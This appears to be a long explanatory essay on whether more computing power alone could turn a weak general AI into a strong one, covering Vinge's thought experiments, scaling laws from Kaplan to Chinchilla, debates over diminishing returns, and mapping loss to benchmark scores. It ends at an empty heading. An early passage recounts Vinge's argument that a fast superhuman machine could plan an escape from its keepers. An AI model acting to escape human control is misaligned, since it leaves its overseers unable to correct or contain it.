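# Whether computing power alone could turn a weak general AI into a strong one

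## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence has improved alongside the hardware it runs on, and people in the field have long argued about how much hardware alone could improve it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave perhaps the earliest clear statement of the problem in *Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He distinguished two ways a machine could outdo people. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs faster than ours. "Strong superhumanity" takes more than a higher clock speed, and Vinge conceded that he could not say precisely what it would be like.

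Vinge drew the distinction while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. A humanlike mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have about 19,000 years to plan its escape for every week that passed outside. Vinge counted such a mind as only weakly superhuman. He then imagined speeding up a dog's mind instead and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At the same speed-up, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no, but he gave no argument for it.

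Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, put nearly the same question to an internet mailing list, asking about a human brain as well as a dog's. He answered yes, because trained dogs could carry out the steps of a clever program, though the cleverness would then be in the program rather than in the dogs. Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, doubted that time would be enough even for humans, arguing that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, however long he worked at it. Yudkowsky (1997), in another reply, thought the answer depended on whether intelligence means operations per second, in which case a fast enough dog is a superintelligence, or smartness, which no amount of speed would provide.

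### Weak and strong general systems

The present-day version of the question replaces the dog with an artificial general intelligence (AGI) of poor quality. A *weak general system*, informally called "dumb AGI", can attempt nearly any cognitive task but does most of them worse than a capable human. A *strong general system*, or "smart AGI", performs at or above the level of human experts on nearly all cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than Vinge's strong superhumanity, which lies somewhere beyond human experts.

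Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) explains that the range of a system's abilities is separate from their quality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, were general even though they were barely articulate.

Researchers disagree about whether the models of 2026 count as weak general systems. Some think such systems have existed for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because a model that predicts text well must learn a great deal about the world and can then attempt an open-ended set of tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, denied that the models of the day were general at all. They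 argued that high scores on known tests are poor evidence of flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which is what the term originally meant.

Other people think the models have nearly left the weak category, or have already left it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, wrote that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was "almost" AGI. By AGI he meant a model as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He had the model pick a research question, find the data and write the paper, and on a first read he thought the paper was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

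In the same month, Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, prepared with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Inc. Russia, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had successfully completed a series of technical checks by 27 November, but the institute that offers a prize for the problem had not yet recognised it as solved. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while fully autonomous driving still does not exist. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two. He evidently does not think AGI is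 here yet, but Inc. Russia reports that he now gives a 65% chance of it arriving before 2028, up from 50%.

No measurement will settle this soon, because there is no generally accepted test for AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) acknowledges this after reviewing the many tests that researchers have proposed. A model that helps to prove a famous conjecture but cannot shorten a paper fits neither definition well. The language models of the early 2020s are probably the clearest examples of a weak general system. Their successors therefore provide evidence on the question, but their developers changed the methods along with the hardware, so the effect of computing power alone is hard to isolate.

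### Compute, training and loss

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a job takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A language model uses compute in two phases. During *training*, a program runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. *Inference* is the use of the finished model. Poleg, in *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, compares training to the cost of producing a film and inference to the cost of streaming it.

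Models read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token, and inference takes two. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating a 1,000-token answer with it would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. In this example, training uses as much compute as generating 30 billion answers.

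The usual measure of a model during training is its *loss*, the error in its predictions of the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Its loss there is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the overall loss is the average of these values. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives 4.61. Lower is better, but even the best possible model would have some loss, because text is not perfectly predictable. Many names could follow the words "her name was", for example. The *reducible loss* is the part above this unavoidable minimum. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data and compute.

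Many developers add a further stage, *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it according to its scores, so that it is trained to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text. One measure of this success is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, often 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

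### Three readings of "compute alone"

A good deal of the argument over whether compute alone is enough comes from people who mean different things by "alone".

On the strictest reading of the question, the trained model stays the same and runs on more or faster hardware. Its parameters are fixed, so the extra hardware only lets it make more use of what it has already learned. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at very high speed fits this reading.

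On a looser reading, more computing power means using the same training method to produce a new, bigger model from more data. This would be like giving the dog in Vinge's thought experiment a larger brain and a longer upbringing, which the experiment does not consider. Two early models from OpenAI show how different the results can be under the two readings. GPT-2, released in 2019, would have produced the same mediocre text on a faster machine, only sooner. GPT-3, released in 2020, had nearly the same design but over a hundred times as many parameters, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. The looser reading stretches the phrase "compute alone", though, because somebody has to find the additional data.

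On the most generous reading, the system uses its hardware to look for better methods. If it succeeds, *algorithmic efficiency* rises, meaning that the system needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that models increasingly help to develop their successors and that this drives the lab's recent leap in results. This is a company's account of its own products, and it gives no figure. Even if it is accurate, hardware alone is not responsible, because the improvement also depends on the new ideas that the search finds. The system must also be good enough at AI research to find them, which is doubtful for a weak one.

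The answer can thus be no for a fixed model, yes for a larger training run, and something else for a system that does research. Older writing is often unclear about which case it covers. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), from a group that studies the future of AI, examines how performance changes when roughly the same algorithms run on more hardware. That description could equally apply to a finished model or a training program.

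AI Impacts adds that, under any reading, it matters how much hardware is left to add when the system first appears. If the first human-level AGI needs hardware that costs a thousand times as much as a human worker, its owners will struggle to scale it up further. If it needs very little hardware, they can scale it up at once, perhaps to well above human level. Vinge leaned towards the second case. He expected the software to take many false starts, so that by the time it worked, the available machines would be substantially more powerful than a brain.

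### What extra hardware can buy

The hardware can be used in four ways. A larger training run produces a new model, and it is the only one of the four that changes what the system has learned. Longer thinking lets an existing model write more intermediate tokens before it answers. Faster running raises *serial speed*, the rate at which one copy of the system carries out steps that must follow one another. More copies of the model can work side by side.

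A buyer cannot freely exchange one of these for another. With a hundred times the inference compute, one copy can think for a hundred times as many tokens, or a hundred copies can work at once. Making a single copy a hundred times faster is harder because each token depends on the tokens before it, and adding chips speeds up such a chain only to a point. Vinge's thought experiment about a dog increases only the speed of its mind.

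Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind similarly separates scaling (bigger models, more data and more compute per query) from large groups of cooperating agents and from self-improvement, in an essay on what might follow AGI that the Russian site iXBT summarised in *Что будет после AGI* (2026). More agents are harder to coordinate, and errors can spread among them. Genewein thinks greater speed and numbers could be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence, although scaling alone does not guarantee every ability a superintelligence would need. But he starts from an AGI that already works at human level. Many copies of a weaker system would be less promising if they all made the same mistakes.

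### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Current learning methods gain less from each added unit of compute than from the one before. Two different curves fit that description, and they lead to different expectations of what more compute would do.

In a *power law*, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Reducible loss follows such a law fairly closely in published fits, and the formula for the total loss L then has the form

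L = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is the floor, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the floor is 1.5 and that ten times the compute always removes a fifth of the reducible loss. This corresponds to an α of about 0.097.

| Training compute (relative) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
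| 100 | 0.64 | 2.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

The proportion stays the same, but the absolute gains shrink from 0.20 to 0.16 to 0.13. Halving the reducible loss on this curve would take about 1,300 times the compute.

Under *logarithmic returns*, multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. AI Impacts offers a hypothetical case in which every doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. Here it is for a dull system that starts at 80:

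| Hardware (relative) | IQ | Hardware added for the last 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | – |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 120 | 2 |
| 8 | 140 | 4 |
| 16 | 160 | 8 |

Each step raises the score by the same amount but takes twice as much computing power as the one before. The score has no upper limit, whereas the loss in the earlier table slowly approaches 1.5 without reaching it.

Neither curve shows whether the weak system becomes a strong one, because that depends on how much more a system can do with each extra point of IQ or each hundredth cut from its loss. AI Impacts suggests, for example, that 20 points above the smartest human might be enough to make breakthroughs in areas of science where thousands of researchers had failed. Discoveries could then grow explosively even if IQ grew only logarithmically with hardware. The 20 points per doubling are pure supposition, and AI Impacts says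 nobody knows how an AGI would scale with hardware.

### The case for scale and the case against

People who think scale is enough note that as developers enlarged their training runs, loss fell predictably and models gained abilities that nobody had programmed into them. They see no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which has no special status in the mathematics. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay by a researcher who disagrees and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance treat language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

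The opposing argument is that a lower loss may not produce the missing abilities. Genewein lists continual learning and inventing new concepts among the weaknesses, and reports no consensus on whether existing designs can overcome them. Good data may also run short, and the scaling trend may not continue. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus stresses that scaling laws are empirical observations, like Moore's law for computer chips, and says that the AI scaling trend has begun to fade.

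Marcus is right that scaling laws are only observations, but this proves less than he suggests, because Moore's law was also only an observation and it held for decades. He made his remark about fading in an October 2025 talk, a year before the models that Mollick and Musk were arguing from. We would need measurements to tell whether it was true then or is true now.

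## Measuring how much training compute lowers a model's error

Marcus says the scaling trend has faded. To judge that, we need to know what the trend was. Researchers have measured it in much the same way since 2017.

### How to draw the curve

Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and record the loss that each one reaches. Then they plot loss against compute (or model size, or data) on logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. A power law makes a straight line on such a chart, because taking logarithms of L = k × C^(−α) gives

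log L = log k − α × log C

and the slope of the line is −α. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP reaches a loss of 3.00 and the best one trained with 10²⁰ FLOP reaches 2.38. The hundredfold increase multiplied the loss by 0.79, so α is about 0.05. If the line stays straight, another hundredfold increase will multiply the loss by 0.79 again, and 10²² FLOP should give a loss of about 1.89.

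That last step is the reason for the exercise. A very large training run usually costs too much to repeat, so it helps to know beforehand how good the model will be and how big to make it.

The word "best" matters in the example because the same compute budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot of data. Some balance between the two gives the lowest loss, and the curve should include only that loss.

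### From Hestness to Chinchilla

Joel Hestness and colleagues published the first large study of this kind, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, in 2017. They found that error fell as a power law in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. A better network design lowered the whole line but did not change its slope, which varied only with the task.

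*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on language and covered a much wider range. Its models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss followed a power law in model size (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050), and some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. With the number of parameters held fixed, changing the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 affected the loss only slightly.

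Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and mainly increased model size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

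This advice was wrong, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained over 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They used three methods. In the easiest to picture, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of many sizes on it. Models that were too small or too large for the budget had higher losses, so plotting loss against size gave a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point. They repeated this for nine budgets and drew a line through the nine lowest points.

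They then tested the line by training a model named Chinchilla on Gopher's compute budget, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and over four times as much text. That budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine earlier budgets, so the test required extrapolating far beyond them. It succeeded, as Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 reported parts of a standard text collection and did better on most of the exam-style tests.

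However, the formula in the Chinchilla paper had a mistake. Without the original data, *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) extracted data from a chart in the paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants did not fit the 240 runs used in this analysis. The confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors traced the mistake to the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them.

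The Chinchilla paper added further error by rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the part of the loss due to limited data by 13% at 100 billion tokens. The faulty formula implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected formula gives about 20, which supports the paper's main recommendation.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

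### A million times the compute, or ninety

Kaplan's law for compute has no floor:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much, because (2²⁰)^(−0.05) is one half.

The Chinchilla formula separates the loss into three parts:

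L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the minimum error, the second term is the error added by using a finite model, and the third is the error added by training it on a finite amount of text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. For Gopher it gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered its error by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raised it by 0.09.

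When each compute budget C is split optimally between model size and training data, both penalties shrink as C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28). Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90 times the compute.

| | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | none | 1.69 | 1.82 |
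| What shrinks | the whole loss | the part above the floor | the part above the floor |
| Exponent for compute | 0.050 | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut from 10 times the compute | 11% | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve it | about 1,000,000 times | about 90 times | about 50 times |

Kaplan's figure of a million is the factor by which training compute must grow to halve the whole loss. The Chinchilla figure of ninety is so much smaller mostly because it is for halving only the part of the loss above the floor.

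The Chinchilla formula also gives the compute needed to halve the whole loss. To go from 4 to 2, the part above the floor has to fall from 2.31 to 0.31, which takes about half a million times the compute. With the corrected constants, it takes about 1.1 million times. Both figures are close to Kaplan's million, but the agreement is partly luck, because the answer depends on the starting loss. Going from 5 to 2.5 takes only about 10,000 times the compute on the original constants, and no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's own loss of 1.94, because 0.97 is below the floor.

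The slopes support the same conclusion. On a logarithmic chart, a curve with a floor is steep at first and flattens as the loss approaches the floor. At a total loss of about 2.5, the Chinchilla curve has a slope of 0.05, which is Kaplan's exponent. By a loss of 1.94, the slope has fallen to 0.02. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different texts and split them into tokens differently. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also gives the missing floor as one reason the published exponents differ, and advises researchers to include a floor in future.

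Reducible loss is the better measure to track because it is the only part of the loss that more training can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 30%, but that is a small reduction in absolute terms. At Chinchilla's size, only 0.25 of reducible loss remains, so ten times the compute removes about 0.07.

The formula also shows that hardware alone can lower the loss only so far. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the second term would vanish, the third would stay the same, and the loss would fall only to 1.85. Enlarging the model and the text together could reach that limit with about 15 times Chinchilla's compute, or about 60 times with the corrected constants. Lowering the loss further requires more text as well as more chips, or some way of learning more from the same text.

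### The scaling paradox

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and long-term risk, found these returns shockingly poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he restated Kaplan's law in terms of accuracy, defined as one divided by the loss. The compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as the 11th and the parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists generally regard a problem as manageable if the computation needed to solve it grows as some fixed power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely higher than 3. By Ord's count, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. He wrote that in most areas of life we would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources, and would worry about a method that kept needing such increases.

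Scaling still produced clear improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord's explanation is that companies had a lot of room to spend more. When the scaling laws appeared, a big company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the prize was a system that might do a large share of all human work. Financial returns can also grow much faster than accuracy. The laws were valuable because they made the gains from this spending predictable. Ord calls them "a proof of poor but predictable scaling, rather than impressive scaling".

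The 20th power is the weakest part of Ord's argument, because it treats a loss of zero as perfection, which no model can reach on real text. If accuracy means one divided by the reducible loss, the Chinchilla constants give a power of about 6.5, or 5.6 after the correction. Both are much lower than 20 but still well above 3, so Ord's argument still holds with smaller numbers.

Ord also thinks the Chinchilla results make the outlook for scaling worse, because the paper's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. A floor on the loss would produce such a bend even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw a bend in the best model size for each compute budget, which a floor would not explain, and they left it for later work.

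The economist Scott Sumner published most of a reply to Ord before Ord's essay appeared. In Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* (November 2024), he argued that language models must gain less and less from more text. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics books would not know even twice as much economics after reading a hundred more. He also cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes.

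Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who had followed scaling for years, replied in the comments that Sumner was right but was not telling AI researchers anything new. Returns had diminished from the start, and researchers had measured how fast and used the measurements to design their models. Gwern's short post *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* accordingly argues that the phrase should mean "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws".

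On that definition, a disappointing model is not by itself evidence of diminishing returns. Gwern listed several things that might have happened to the models in the news. Training might have failed outright. The models might have predicted text less well than the scaling curve implied. They might have had only 10 times GPT-4's compute, in which case modest gains were to be expected. Or they might have predicted text as well as forecast, without this leading to better test scores or more satisfied users. Only the second would mean that the scaling law had broken down.

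Ord and Gwern agree more than they first appear to. Ord objects that reducing error has always taken a very large increase in compute, while Gwern's definition concerns whether the required increase has changed. Ord has since written that the scaling laws may well hold without any deviation, but that each further tenfold increase in compute has less practical value. Marcus's claim that the trend has faded could mean either that the laws no longer hold or that further increases are less useful, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

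Poor returns can still produce steady progress if the inputs grow fast enough. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year. At that rate it grows tenfold every 20 months, and under the Chinchilla formula, each tenfold increase would cut the reducible loss by 30%. These steady gains depend on Moore's law, or on something else that keeps compute growing exponentially, though a reader in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* asked whether they were "kind of the opposite of Moore's law". When the growth in compute slows, progress along this curve slows too.

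### Why a power law?

There is no settled explanation of why language models' error follows a power law. Most theories start from the text. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, a power law in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. The things a model must learn in order to predict text may be distributed in a similar way.

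*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives the scaling law from this idea. It assumes that prediction requires many separate skills, or "quanta", each of which a model either has or lacks. A model learns the most useful skills first. For example, it picks up spelling and common grammar, which help with nearly every sentence, before it might learn how a particular chess opening continues, which helps with very few. If the usefulness of the skills follows a power law, so does the loss that remains after the model has learned the first n of them.

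If, for illustration, the usefulness of the kth skill on the list is proportional to 1/k^1.34, the reducible loss that remains after a model learns the first n skills is proportional to 1/n^0.34. If each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can learn ten times as many skills, and its reducible loss falls by a little over half. The amount of data needed grows faster than the number of parameters. A skill ten times further down the list is about 22 times rarer, so a model needs about 22 times as much text to see it as often. On this account, returns diminish because the model, much like Sumner's reader of economics books, learned the most useful things first, and what remains is rarer and less useful.

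This theory predicts that the exponent for data is clearly smaller than the exponent for parameters. Hoffmann's original constants fit this prediction (0.28 for data and 0.34 for parameters), but the corrected constants (0.37 and 0.35) and Kaplan's (0.095 and 0.076) do not. The mismatch does not refute the theory, because the prediction strictly applies to models trained on the same text many times, and these models mostly were not. But it suggests that the simplest version of the theory leaves something out.

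*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also starts from word frequencies but makes no assumption about skills. Its theorems lead from Zipf's law to Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different words grows with the length of a text, then to a law about long-range dependence, and finally to neural scaling. If this is right, the scaling curve depends at least as much on language as on the kind of network.

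The evidence for this family of theories is weaker than one would expect from the number of proofs. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) points out that many of the proofs concern linear or kernel regression, which are far simpler than the methods behind language models. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes experiments in which Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) found power laws even with data that had no obvious power law in it, such as random walks on graphs. Networks may produce the curve themselves. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference can produce a power law whatever the frequencies in the data.

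*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) takes the second view furthest, proposing that a whole class of systems shares the same exponents and that changes to the network or the data affect only the constants that multiply the power-law terms. It builds partly on an earlier result that the exponent for model size is one third, which is close to the 0.34 and 0.35 in the two Chinchilla fits.

The dispute matters for what new methods could achieve. If the exponents are fixed, an improvement within the current family of methods cuts the compute needed to reach any given error by the same factor, but the next tenfold increase in compute still lowers error by as little as before. Ord describes recent algorithmic progress this way, and Hestness and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed network designs. If the data sets the exponent, extra hardware still wouldn't change the slope of the curve,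 but better data could make it steeper. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) found some support for the effect of better data when they beat power-law scaling by selecting their training data carefully.

### How the measurement misleads

The graphs in the Kaplan paper make the returns to compute look larger than they are. Ord noticed that the axes are cut so that each line runs from one corner to the other, which makes the loss appear to fall steeply. In the graph for compute, the horizontal axis covers many factors of ten, while the vertical axis covers about half of one. Any power law would look the same if graphed this way, however weak the returns, so a reader has to judge the returns from the numbers on the axes rather than the slope of the line.

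Faults in the training runs can distort the curve in ways that are much harder to see. The training program adjusts the parameters in small steps, which normally shrink on a planned schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, they used losses from partway through these long runs to represent shorter ones. Partway through, the steps are still too large, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to end there. This error is greatest for short runs, so small budgets appeared to favour smaller models trained for longer. As a result, the ideal model size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

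*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* instead attributes most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table is a tiny fraction of a huge model, but it matters in a small one. A network with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters outside the table and, with Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, about 26 million inside it, so leaving out the table halves the model's apparent size. Many of Kaplan's models were small enough for this to matter. Both explanations could be right, since the errors push in the same direction. Together they led several companies to build models that were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

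Extrapolation is riskier than a good fit makes it look. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several collections of training runs. On one of them the formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. On another collection the error grew more than sixfold. The paper proposes a formula of its own, which roughly halved the error within the range on the first collection but did hardly any better far outside it. (In a second test on that collection, the new formula won easily at every distance.)

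*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) connects the difficulty of extrapolating to the Rashomon effect in statistics, in which different models fit the same data about equally well. Two curves that agree at every data point can be far apart a thousand times beyond the data. Extrapolation can still work, as it did for Chinchilla, and Delphi, a recent project cited in *Ambiguous Fits*, claims scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit.

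Kaplan and colleagues found that their own laws had to fail at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, their law for compute predicted a lower loss than their law for data allowed. They wondered whether this was where language models would run out of things to learn from text. Chinchilla's training run came close to that point two years later without anything unusual happening. The contradiction came mostly from Kaplan's advice to add so little data as compute grew, and it nearly disappears when data grows in step with the model.

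The floor is the least certain number because nobody has seen a model reach it. Researchers infer it from how the curve bends at losses well above it, and small errors there change the estimate a lot. Hoffmann's fit puts the floor at 1.69, while the corrected fit, on largely the same runs, puts it at 1.82. At Chinchilla's size, the reducible loss is 0.25 under the first fit and 0.16 under the second, so more than a third of the remaining improvement implied by Hoffmann's fit may not be possible.

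The floor also measures how unpredictable a particular body of text is, and it is not a limit on what a model can do. *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* cites experiments in which models adapted to classification kept improving at it while their loss on the original task was levelling off near its floor. Kaplan and colleagues similarly suspected that close to the floor even a small drop in loss might bring a significant improvement in quality.

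## Converting lower error into ability on tasks

A scaling law predicts the loss a larger training run will reach, but not what a model with that loss can do. This matters because a weak general system becomes a strong one only by getting better at tasks.

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with any one ability. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. If the model learned to add perfectly, its loss on those tokens would fall from 4.6 to zero, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.0005. Training with ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the average loss by about 0.07. That drop could include over a hundred improvements like this one, or none if the model only gets slightly better at guessing common words.

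Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds to ability across changes in model size and design, as long as the training data stays the same. With different data, the correspondence can fail. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do.

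Loss predicts ability much less reliably than compute predicts loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines existing data on the relation between loss and task scores. A simple linear law fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### From compute to a test score

Many forecasters skip the loss and plot scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, directly against compute. A score has a bottom, which on a multiple-choice test is the result of guessing, and a top, where every answer is right. Between the two, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve:

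score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

Here y₀ is the lowest score, L is the height of the rise, b sets how steep the rise is and a sets where it happens. In an invented test with four choices per question, suppose y₀ is 25%, L is 75%, b is 2 and the middle of the rise is at 10²³ FLOP. Models trained with 10²¹, 10²², 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would score about 26%, 34%, 63%, 91% and 99%. The first tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points, the next two add 29 each, and the last adds 8. Someone who had seen only the two smallest models, or only the two largest, would conclude that compute hardly helps.

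Real models scatter widely around any such curve, partly because some developers are much better than others at *post-training*, the further training that follows the main run on text and teaches a model to follow instructions, solve problems or answer in a preferred style. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates an upper bound instead of an average. For each amount of training compute, this bound is the score that 98% of models do not exceed. The fit counts a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models lie above it.

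The researchers used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and more than 2,000 others that they tested themselves. To check whether the bounds hold over time, they sorted the leaderboard models into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted a curve to each period's models and checked it against the next period's.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Bound at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the bound hold? |
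|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 82.8% | mostly |
| BBH | varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% | yes |
| MATH Level 5 | hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | no, it rose |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | yes |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | yes |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models under the old bound stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The old bounds also mostly held for the models the researchers tested themselves, some of which came out as late as March 2026. Mathematics was again the main exception.

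If the bound for a given amount of compute stays the same over time, scoring above it requires a larger training run, so these four benchmarks are fairly good evidence that scale matters most. But the researchers checked their curves only within the range of compute that the earlier models covered. They showed that a bound fitted in autumn still held in winter, which is a much easier test than predicting the scores of a model with ten times the compute. Taking compute into account also improved the predictions less than one might expect. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, against 2.2 for the S-curve. Developers who can afford large runs may also have better data and more skill, and the effects of these would show up in the curve as effects of compute.

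Small models improved much more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the beginning and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this gain came from extra compute, since training a model of that size takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens and 2.3 × 10²⁴ on 30 trillion. Post-training probably explains much of the rest in mathematics, because models that had only been through the main training run scored far below the best attainable score there, but close to it on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge.

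### What a flattening score shows

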